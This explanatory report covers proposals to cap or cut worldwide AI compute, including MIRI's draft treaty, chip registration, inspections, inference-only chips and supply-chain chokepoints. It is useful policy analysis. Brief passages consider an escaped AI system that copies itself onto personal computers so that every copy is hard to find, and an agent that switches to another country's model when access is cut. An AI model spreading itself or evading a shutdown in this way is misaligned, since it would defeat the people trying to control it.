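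Scher and colleagues give the United States and China this role because most frontier AI development takes place there. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They expect most other countries to join, since only members could buy AI chips.

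The two vetoes are a weakness when the United States or China is the suspect. Any member could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council would first have to approve the visit by consensus, so either country could block inspections on its own territory. The host could also reject individual inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

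The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, which bars members from refusing a challenge inspection, but no member has ever requested one, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). MIRI's draft therefore relies heavily on each government's own spies and satellites. It would also give both governments everything the technical body learned.

### Registering and gathering the chips

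The draft covers any group of AI chips with more processing power than 16 H100s, which fill two standard servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, work together on a task, or are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, faster than almost any home internet line.

Each country would have 120 days to find all these clusters and bring them into declared data centers. It would have to submit a list of the chips with their locations, types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice and get approval before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, since somebody might otherwise repair it in secret.

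Large data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. If a country had too many sites to monitor, the technical body could make it combine them.

An appendix to the draft sets a timetable that conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the agreement itself. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would then have until the end of the second year to find the rest. This slower timetable seems more realistic, because the smallest clusters are by far the hardest to find.

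Most of the world's AI chips are in a fairly small number of large facilities, so the first ten days of the agreement would matter most in an emergency cut. The timetable assumes that governments were already tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement took effect, and had prepared space for the chips they needed to move. If they started only when the emergency began, they would probably miss the early deadlines.

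### What would stop and what could continue

The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Colossus 2 could do that much computing in about 11 minutes at half its rated speed. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a limit ten times higher, 10^25 FLOP, and two other proposals would allow 10^27, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), *How to Catch a GPU*. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Their owners could keep them, but could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train any of them further.

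Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. The developer would have to show its code and training data to the technical body, and use only methods from an approved list. One inspector from each of the two governments would then have to approve the run in writing at the data center. Anyone could do smaller runs without permission. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as training self-driving cars or medical systems.

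Inference on existing models would remain legal, and their owners could use chips freed from training to serve more customers. The world might therefore use almost as much compute as before.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let people build more capable models below the limit. By one estimate, the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. The draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, helps people train it outside declared data centers, or leads to better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

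Restrictions on research may be the hardest part of the agreement to enforce. Scher lists 28 ways to check on researchers, including interviews, resident auditors and rewards for whistleblowers. But he cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that their inventors had developed about half of them with less than eight H100-equivalents. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

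Researchers would still need much more compute to find out which ideas work at a larger scale, and most would probably obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce research on frontier AI to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. The reduction may be smaller if AI systems do most of the research, because a secret project would then need fewer employees who might report it.

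### Turning the cap into a cut

One clause requires an operator to power down a data center's chips if the technical body can't be confident that the site is obeying the rules. Inspectors must then keep verifying that the chips are off. Scher and colleagues think current technology is too easy to tamper with for remote monitoring. Until it improves, a site would probably have to stay off unless inspectors were permanently present. If inspectors were scarce, even the training cap could therefore cause a large cut in computing power, at least at first.

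An emergency cut would need a different trigger, because the clause applies when inspectors are unsure what the chips are doing. In an emergency, everyone might know what the chips were doing and want it to stop. The technical body's emergency powers also don't cover switching off chips. Negotiators could fix this by requiring every declared data center to switch off the same share of its chips, say 90%, for a fixed period. They would also have to decide whether one government could start the cut alone or both had to agree. Letting one government start it alone would invite the same kind of blackmail as Buterin's signatures.

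The draft would also let the technical body limit how fast chips run. Operators could then cut compute by 90% by running every chip at a tenth of its normal speed. That would spread the burden evenly, but inspectors would find a slowed chip much harder to check than a disconnected server.

Governments might well switch chips off first and set up the registers later. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a "last-minute wake-up", in which world leaders act only after AI has caused serious harm. The leaders would first deal with the emergency and then build a system for monitoring compute, which could mean keeping chips off completely or allowing only some verified work. This is closer to what Buterin has in mind, and it would give governments the least time to prepare.

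Such an agreement might not stop a dangerous model that had already spread. Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly simple to shut down an AI system that runs only in data centers, but say that finding every copy could be "effectively impossible" if the system had copied itself onto personal computers. The remaining options they list for further research include shutting down parts of the power grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area, though they don't know whether these would work.

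### How to switch chips off and prove it

Governments would find it easier to prove that a chip was off than what a running chip was doing. A chip that is off uses no electricity and gives off no heat, and an inspector can confirm this without seeing anyone's data. The table compares the main methods, with rough time estimates for a large data center whose operator cooperates.

| Method | Speed | Intrusiveness | Does it work today? |
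|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a whole site | Minutes to hours | Stops every user, but inspectors see little of the inside | Yes |
| Disconnecting selected servers | One day to a week | Inspectors enter the halls and count servers | Yes |
| Inspection visits | Days to arrange, hours to days to carry out | High, especially at military sites | Yes |
| Cameras and seals | Days to weeks to install, then continuous | Moderate but permanent | Yes |
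| Power and heat readings | Almost immediate once sensors are in place | Low | Yes for a full shutdown, poorly for anything else |

Cutting power to a whole site is the most reliable method. Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as the last resort that would work even if every more sophisticated method failed, because once the chips are gathered in one facility, its operator can cut their power from a single point. The operator would also have to disconnect the on-site power, and large sites in the same region would have to go offline in stages.

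Disconnecting only some of the servers would spare the most valuable uses, such as those in hospitals, but it takes more work. Suppose Colossus 2 consisted entirely of racks with 72 Blackwell chips, each rack equal to about 180 H100s. It would then have about 8,200 racks. If disconnecting and sealing a rack took one person ten minutes, a team of 50 would need:

8,200 × 10 minutes ÷ 50 ≈ 27 hours

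The operator could shut down the same racks by software much sooner than inspectors could seal them. Inspectors would need the extra day or so to make sure nobody could secretly turn the racks back on.

Inspections need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that foreign inspectors visit a data center, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. They think this could start immediately if governments allowed access. Barnett and colleagues give periodic inspections and continuous monitoring their highest grade for readiness. They give a medium grade to gathering chips in declared data centers, and the lowest to mechanisms inside a chip that would report its location or restrict its use.

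Between visits, inspectors would rely mainly on cameras and seals. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. A seal on a server's power connection would show whether anyone had reconnected the server, and a camera would show who did it. Neither would have to reveal what the server had been used for. The IAEA depends on countries letting it in, and data center inspectors would too.

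Power readings are much better for confirming that a site is off than for finding out what it is doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the readings could reliably distinguish training from other work if a government was trying to disguise it. It would be hard to hide that a data center that normally draws a gigawatt is still running. A meter on the grid connection would miss electricity from turbines on the site, but thermal images would help detect its use, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat.

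Power meters could still miss small amounts of computing. A closed data center might need a megawatt for lighting, pumps and security. That much power could instead run about 1,000 H100s, which would reach the draft's training limit in 12 days. Inspectors would therefore need seals or cameras as well as meters.

A 90% cut would be harder to verify than a complete shutdown, because the remaining chips could still train a model. A tenth of Colossus 2, running at half speed, could perform 10^24 operations in about two hours. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. The slow outside connection would be fast enough to answer users' questions in text, but too slow for the group to join an efficient large training run. They think this would take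 only minor changes to existing equipment, whereas most of the methods they examined need years of research.

A government could restart chips that had only been switched off. If it expelled the inspectors and restarted a site the size of Colossus 2, the site could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as large as the largest known runs of 2025, in four days at half speed. Under the draft's procedure for disputes, a country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, so the run could finish before the explanation was due.

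Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips instead, which would make a restart much slower, but they didn't think the benefit clearly justified the cost. They mention other ways to make leaving the agreement harder. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, adopt a lock similar to Buterin's, or move important equipment to a third country. For a cut of one or two years, storing some essential parts abroad, such as the cables that connect the racks, might be enough.

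### Chips that nobody declares

Governments can switch off only the chips they know about. The next table shows how long an undeclared cluster running at half its rated speed would take to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and how easily others could find it.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | How easy it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | Very hard to hide |
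| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Usually possible, unless somebody is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Looks like many ordinary buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | Fits in a 12-meter shipping container |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 2 years | No reliable method |

Sales records are a good place to start looking for the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures, which trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to particular owners. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Switching off only the 15.7 million would cut computing power by 78%. Finding and switching off all but the last million could cut it by 95%, which is within Buterin's range. But the remaining million would be about a sixth of what the five best-equipped American developers had at the end of 2025.

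Sales records don't always show where chips are. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by the time they wrote. Even an honest list based on official sales would omit those chips, and the Chinese government might not know where they all were.

Satellites can find the larger sites. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a building of only about 2,000 square meters, but its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building that size. A site with 1,000 has cooling units that look like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and a site with 100 can use the same kind of air conditioning as 43% of American commercial buildings.

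Koopmanschap and Barten cite one test of a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and they acknowledge that their boundary of about 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A constant load of 10 MW is easy for the local utility to spot, but it might belong to a factory, a hospital campus or a Bitcoin mine. US officials have identified 137 mining sites, some of which draw hundreds of megawatts. Inspectors could visit all of these sites, but not the millions of customers that draw 100 kW.

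All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out a government hiding a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. At half speed, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about two months, while 10,000 would need 19 months. The smaller site could therefore finish such a run during a two-year cut but not during a one-year cut.

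Whistleblowers may reveal secret sites that satellites miss. A large site needs technicians, builders and suppliers, and the draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad. A site with a few hundred chips needs hardly any staff, so fewer people could report it.

Someone could also divide a large training run among many small clusters. The original draft banned this, but it would have been hard to detect because each site could stay below the limit and its owner could deny any link to the others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a correction from April 2026, under which a cluster now also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of fast memory combined, the amount in 16 H100s.

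The memory rule matters because some slower chips have as much memory as an H100. The original limit allowed about 50 of Nvidia's older A100 chips at one site, but the new one allows only 16 of the 80 GB version. MIRI calculates from a simulation that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret training run and require five times as many sites, bringing the total to tens of thousands. Technicians would have to visit each site. MIRI had not yet published the full report behind these figures when it announced the change.

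### Is a limit of 16 chips too strict?

Sixteen H100s would take an absurdly long time to train a leading model. If each performs about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit format and the chips run at half that rate, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10^10 seconds, or about 2,000 years

By this reasoning, the limit could be several times higher. Even if methods became ten times more efficient, 64 H100s would still take about 50 years.

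Newer training methods use the 8-bit format, which cuts the 2,000 years to about 1,000. More importantly, the draft's ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times smaller than the run in this example. Sixteen H100s could reach it in two years, and 64 in six months. The authors chose such a low ceiling because they expect models to become more capable for the same amount of computation. At a threefold improvement each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match today's run of 5 × 10^26 after t years, where:

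3^t = 500, so t ≈ 5.7 years

This reply is convincing for an agreement that might last decades. The research ban should slow the improvement, but it may not stop it entirely. Another reason for setting the limit at 16 chips is that very few private individuals own that many, so a stricter limit would affect more ordinary users and be harder to enforce.

The reply is much weaker for an emergency cut. Two years of progress at threefold a year would reduce the 1,000 years to about 110, so no single cluster of 16 or even 64 chips could train a leading model before the cut ended. A higher limit would spare universities and small companies, and leave inspectors with fewer sites to find. It would also make secretly combining clusters easier, but if the cut were brief, organizing thousands of clusters would take up much of it.

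Neither limit would prevent people from running an existing model. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 GB of memory if each parameter takes one byte, so it could fit on 16 H100s.

### Where the United States and China stand

The two governments have begun to talk about AI risks, but neither has publicly shown signs of wanting an agreement like MIRI's. On September 25, 2026, after President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence," so the talks may not be limited to the kind of system MIRI wants to ban.

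ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments. They describe the same two results: a dialogue about risks and benefits, which China calls an "AI Dialogue", and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The quoted passages contain no limits on training or compute and no promise to register chips or admit inspectors.

On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the next Trump–Xi meeting, planned for the following week in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to impose new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.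 A training cap would require him to give up much of that lead, as Scher and colleagues admit.

MIRI's draft includes a possible path from informal talks to a full agreement. Governments would begin with joint declarations and limited disclosures about chips. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and exchange confidential lists of their data centers before negotiating limits and testing ways to verify them. By November 10 the United States and China had agreed to create one such channel but had announced no exchange of data center lists.

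In an emergency, one government could still use the channel to warn the other about an escaped AI system and propose that both switch off their data centers at the same time. But without a register or inspectors, neither could be sure that the other had done so.

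## Halting the production of chips that can train models

An agreement to switch off AI chips works only if governments can find the chips. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), chips are much easier to track before they leave the factory, because a small number of plants make nearly all the advanced ones. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on how governments could use this. Under their "hardwired pause", which would last about ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and switch to chips that can only run existing ones.

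### How the hardwired pause would work

Three of the authors, Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of Berkeley, summarized the plan in an article for Mint (2026). Governments would halt production of chips that can train models, including those Nvidia now sells to data centers. Chipmakers would produce inference-only chips instead, and owners would retire their old chips as the new ones became available. Some chips that can train models could remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would have to declare what they were doing.

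Until the old chips were gone, governments would have to register them and verify that nobody was using them to train frontier models, much as MIRI's draft would require. Fithian told Nautilus that the tools for this are still being developed and will probably take some time to become reliable. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the US government, said in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* (2026) that no current technology could confirm with confidence that China had stopped.

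Like a training cap, the plan does not restrict inference. Barnett and colleagues point out that such measures matter less once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Inference-only chips could still help if each one ran only approved models. An escaped model would then have fewer machines to run on as the old chips went out of use, but this would take years.

### What training needs that inference doesn't

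A model consists mostly of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a table of weights, W, to get a new list, y:

y = Wx

Inference passes a text through all the layers to produce one token (a word or part of a word), then repeats the process for the next. Training begins the same way, but then compares the output with the desired one and works backward through the layers. At each layer it needs three more calculations:

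e_x = Wᵀe_y

G = e_y xᵀ

W ← W − ηG

Here e_y measures how the model's error would change if each number in y changed slightly, and e_x is the same measure for x. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The table G shows how much each weight contributed to the error. The last line changes the weights by a small step, η, to reduce the error.

Training therefore takes about six operations per weight for each token, compared with two for inference. It also needs far more memory. A common setup stores 16 bytes for each weight, because it keeps a precise copy of the weight, its entry in G and running averages from earlier steps. A model with a trillion weights then needs 16,000 GB, the memory of 200 H100s, while inference can run in 1,000 GB or less. The chips in a large training run must also constantly exchange results.

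Inference produces tokens one at a time, so its speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can read the model's weights from memory, as AI Central's *Cerebras* explains. A chip with modest arithmetic power can therefore be very good at inference.

It is harder to make a chip that can't train models. The extra calculations in training are also multiplications, so a chip that can multiply any two tables can do them if a programmer presents the transposed weights, Wᵀ, as another layer. Scher and Thiergart cite a blogger who trained a model on Inferentia, a chip Amazon designed for inference. They think companies could develop truly inference-only chips within one to four years, perhaps by fixing the order in which a chip performs its operations.

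A chip could also have too little memory for training, or connections too slow for thousands of chips to work together. It could instead accept only weights that carry a regulator's digital signature, and be unable to change them afterward. Holliday says chipmakers could restrict the chips to models approved after passing safety tests. Unlike Buterin's weekly lock, a signature check would need no clock, but attackers could look for the same kinds of flaws in its firmware.

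Prompt processing also complicates a halt on training chips. A chip processes the whole prompt at once, which, like training, requires a great deal of arithmetic. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes how the industry has begun to use separate hardware for processing prompts and for generating answers. Nvidia, for example, bought the inference business of the chip company Groq for $20 billion in December 2025. A regulator could allow the answer-generating chips with little worry, but data centers would still need chips to process prompts, and a chip that does this well has much of the arithmetic power that training requires.

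### Building one model into a chip

Taalas, a startup in Toronto, has made a chip that can run only one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the chip, called the HC1. An ordinary AI chip keeps the model's weights in memory and spends about 90% of its energy moving data. Taalas builds the weights into the circuits during manufacture, so a single transistor both stores part of the model and does the multiplication. Software cannot change these weights. A small area of ordinary memory holds the conversation so far.

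Taalas claims that the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, but nobody has published an independent test. The card draws about 200 watts and can run in an air-cooled server.

Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. At that many weights per chip, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips, each holding a different part of it. Together they would draw about 25 kW, roughly a fifth as much as a rack of Blackwell chips, though passing results between so many chips would slow them down.

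Companies have had little reason to buy such chips because a better model usually comes out within months. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday expect a pause to make the chips more attractive, since an approved model would stay current for years.

But if an approved model turned out to be dangerous, its developer couldn't correct the weights. Governments would have to scrap the chips or rely on filters around them. They would therefore need to be much surer that a model is safe before approving it than companies are before releasing one today, because companies can release a fix the next week.

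### Improving AI with inference alone

Much of the computation used to improve models is now inference. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task require only inference, while adjusting the weights to favor the better attempts requires training. If the attempts take 80% of the computation, a developer who broke the rules could run them on inference-only chips and use training-capable chips for just the other 20%. A run that would otherwise need 250,000 training-capable chips could then be done with 50,000 hidden ones.

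This would work much less well on chips with built-in weights. The developer's new model would soon differ from the one in the chips, so the attempts would come from an outdated model. The developer could still collect the old model's best answers and train a new model on them. Somala describes in *Ban the H20* how reasoning models already produce training data that makes their successors stronger. Training the successor would still require training-capable chips, but fewer of them.

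Even the HC1 allows some changes, because its memory can hold adapters, small tables of corrections that the chip adds to the fixed weights. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. A typical adapter for it might contain:

2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many

Developers normally train adapters on training-capable chips, though they need far fewer than for a new model. In principle, they could use inference alone, by making small random changes to an adapter and keeping the ones that improve the model's score. This is very inefficient, but inference would be plentiful during the pause. Governments could ban adapters or require a regulator to sign each one. A ban would remove the easiest way to correct a fault in a built-in model.

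People can also get better results from a model without changing it at all. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists several methods, including letting the model reason for longer, running it many times and giving it software tools. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and a program can check the answers, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − 0.99^n

That gives 63% for 100 attempts and over 99.99% for 1,000. Looking for security flaws in software is often a task of this kind, so cheap and fast inference could make an existing model more dangerous during the pause.

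Holliday says AI systems couldn't use inference-only chips to train their own successors. This seems right for chips with built-in weights and no adapters. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation, and AI could still improve a good deal in ten years without crossing it.

### The companies that could stop production

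Very few companies can do the hardest steps in making AI chips.

| Step | Who does it | Effect of stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision mirrors for lithography machines | Zeiss (Germany), the only supplier | No new machines, but existing ones keep working |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker | No new machines, but existing ones keep working |
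| Advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan), almost all of them | Also stops most new processors for phones and computers |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) and Micron (United States), the only makers | Stops most AI chips and little else |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC, with no rival of similar scale | Stops most AI chips and little else |

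ASML gets the most attention, and *AI Breakout Time* argues that governments could lock down the whole supply chain by controlling this one company. But ASML's existing machines would keep printing chips if it stopped selling new ones. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* says the machines have remote kill switches, intended mainly for use if China invades Taiwan. Using the switches would halt production quickly, but it would also stop the production of advanced chips unrelated to AI.

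Memory and packaging are better targets than processor production. *Measured from the feed* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. Governments could therefore stop production of most AI chips without taking phones and laptops off the market. Factories could also keep making chips like the HC1, which needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging.

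Banning only high-bandwidth memory would not stop all production of chips that can train models, because the American company Cerebras makes dinner-plate-sized chips that can train models using on-chip memory. Inspectors would have to check chip designs as well as parts.

Secret chip production is unlikely for now. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that chip factories are hard to hide, unlike data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. They would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track and, in the worst case, everywhere. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* argues that stealing TSMC's methods wouldn't be enough to replace the company, because no single employee knows the whole process. A simpler way to make chips would undermine these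 arguments, but *The Closing Window* calls that possibility speculative.

China comes closest to having its own supply chain. Fithian says it can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still imports other components. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* cited an estimate that a new US policy would let Chinese buyers purchase nearly a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips China's factories would make that year. This implies that China would make fewer than 500,000. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so China's output would be less than 2% of the 30 to 40 million H100-equivalents that the world might add in 2026.

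That is still a lot of chips if everyone else has stopped. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. If these were Blackwell chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s, a run of that size would need at least:

100,000 × 2.5 × 5 months = 1.25 million H100-months

The chips China makes in one year could do this in about two and a half months. The hardwired pause therefore assumes that the United States and China both want to stop if each can verify that the other has stopped.

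### How slowly the old chips would disappear

Halting production doesn't switch anything off. If a fixed share r of the chips fails or goes out of use each year, the share left after t years is (1 − r)^t:

| Lost each year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
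| 30% | 70% | 49% | 17% | 3% |

If the world's compute shrank by 10% a year, a 90% cut would take almost 22 years. Over the one or two years that Buterin has in mind, the world would lose less than a fifth of its compute.

The actual rate of decline is hard to predict. AI chips now stay in use for three to six years, which suggests a faster decline, but owners often retire them because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. If nobody could buy a replacement, owners would repair old chips and keep them longer.

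After a halt, the computing power in use might still rise at first as owners installed chips they had already bought, unless governments seized those chips. Epoch AI estimates that 4 to 8 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running, and a halt would leave a similar backlog. Governments would also have to decide whether factories could finish the chips already on the production line.

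Halting chip production stops computing power from growing. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), growth during a pause makes cheating more attractive, because a country that secretly resumes development can catch up with the frontier sooner.

Governments could retire old chips faster by making owners exchange them for inference-only ones. If factories made inference-only chips as fast as they made AI chips in 2026, replacing the 50 to 60 million H100-equivalents expected at the end of that year would take a little over a year and a half. Scher and Thiergart allow one to four years for development, so the exchange would take roughly two and a half to six years in total. This would fit into a ten-year pause but is far too slow for an emergency.

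The exchange would also have to include nearly every chip. Krueger (2026) writes in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that he and his co-authors on the hardwired pause believe governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. Fithian is optimistic because businesses keep records of expensive equipment and report it to the tax authorities to get deductions.

This seems too optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to miss a million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the stock they counted. Smugglers have no reason to claim tax deductions. Scher and colleagues' lowest estimate is that smugglers had brought 100,000 H100s into China, and even that is more than 0.1% of the stock expected at the end of 2026.

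If governments missed only 0.1% of the chips, the remaining 50,000 to 60,000 H100-equivalents would need about two years for a training run the size of Astra's. A million H100-equivalents could finish the same run in five or six weeks, although their owners would first have to bring many scattered chips together without anyone noticing. Better training methods would shorten both times as the pause went on.

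### Bans on new data centers

A ban on new data centers also limits the growth of computing power without reducing what already exists. Senator Sanders proposed one in December 2025 to give democracy "a chance to catch up" with AI, as Wilkins reported in *Bernie Sanders Calls for Halt on Construction of New Data Centers*. Krueger reports that 40 of 41 data center ballot measures went against the industry in the November 2026 elections. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after a campaign focused on an immediate halt to data center construction. Governor Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, a Republican, called for a moratorium and won reelection.

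A state can ban new data centers without negotiating with China or designing a new chip, but chip factories would keep making chips. Developers could build in another state or country, as Bitcoin miners did after China banned mining, or put better chips into existing buildings. Amazon's New Carlisle site has about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Colossus 2 has about 1,180. Refitting New Carlisle to match would give Amazon about 50% more compute there without using more electricity for the chips.

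Krueger supports a pause but thinks a moratorium on data centers isn't enough, so he wants to control the chips themselves. A worldwide construction ban would slow growth more than local bans, but it would hold back inference as much as training. The hardwired pause would allow new data centers as long as they contained inference-only chips.

Opponents of a general slowdown dislike construction bans even more. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call broad bans on data centers "poorly-reasoned" and fear that a public backlash against AI would lead to them. The full report from the Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, recommends that Congress ensure data centers can be built in the United States. If automated AI research became too dangerous, Fist, Khan and colleagues would rather give companies incentives to move resources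 away from the riskiest work.

### Could the economy bear it?

Supporters of the hardwired pause think it could avoid severe economic damage, because companies could keep selling access to existing models and factories would have new chips to make. Krueger says it could work without "tanking the U.S. economy". Industry analysts gave this view some support in September, when Amodei's call for a slowdown sent technology shares down. They told the Los Angeles Times, in *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), that companies could keep serving customers with current models if they stopped training new ones. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected no "material slowdown" in growth. Anthropic had just reported quarterly revenue of more than $11.5 billion and its second profitable quarter in a row.

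But they were discussing a pause in AI development, which would leave chipmakers free to sell their existing products. A production halt would hurt chipmakers directly. Nvidia, for example, would have to replace its main products with a kind of chip that other companies might make better. Nvidia's shares fell 3% and Intel's 6% after Amodei and other executives called for a slowdown in AI development, a much milder measure.

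A halt would also put investment at risk. At the time of Sanders's proposal, spending on AI equipment and buildings had accounted for about half of that year's US economic growth, according to Wilkins. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. Investors who paid for that compute expected better models. Spending on inference-only chips could replace some of the lost investment, but only if customers still wanted that much inference from models that had stopped improving.

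Smaller AI companies worry that a slowdown would strengthen the leading labs. David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates that its model is about six months behind the leaders. He told NPR that a freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). Nick Frosst, co-founder of Canada's Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would protect the few labs with the most compute and capital. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development.

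A public agreement would address the complaint about private coordination, but building models into chips could make the leaders' advantage last even longer. A data center that had bought a million chips containing one company's model couldn't switch to a competitor's model without replacing them. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. Regulators might have to cap what developers charge for their models or approve several companies' models for use in chips.

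## Cutting the compute of states that refuse

An agreed cut works only if nearly every large holder of compute takes part. Suppose a country with a share s of the world's compute refuses and everyone else switches off 90%. The fraction still running is:

s + 0.1 × (1 − s)

In Epoch AI's count of clusters with a known location, the United States has 77.6% of the world's computing power and China has 10.8%. If every other country cut its compute by 90%, about 80% of the world's compute would keep running if the United States refused, and about 20% if China did. These shares are uncertain, but either refusal would prevent a 90% worldwide cut and leave the refusing country with more compute than all other countries combined.

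A refusal could also help an AI system that other countries were trying to stop. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that the small program directing an AI agent can switch to another company's model if it loses access to the one it is using. If no American model were available, it could use a Chinese one.

### MIRI's plan for countries that stay out

MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country if its members control the chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Besides the United States and China, the agreement would need countries in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. This coalition could deter outsiders from developing superintelligence, detect those that tried, and disrupt their projects if necessary.

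To encourage countries to join, members would first offer newcomers supervised use of their computing clusters, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Members would block countries that stayed out from buying AI chips or the machines that make them, and would refuse to import those countries' AI services. Members would also forbid their own citizens and companies to fund, teach or equip banned research anywhere. Researchers could take funded jobs in safer research, but would risk arrest if they moved abroad to continue banned work.

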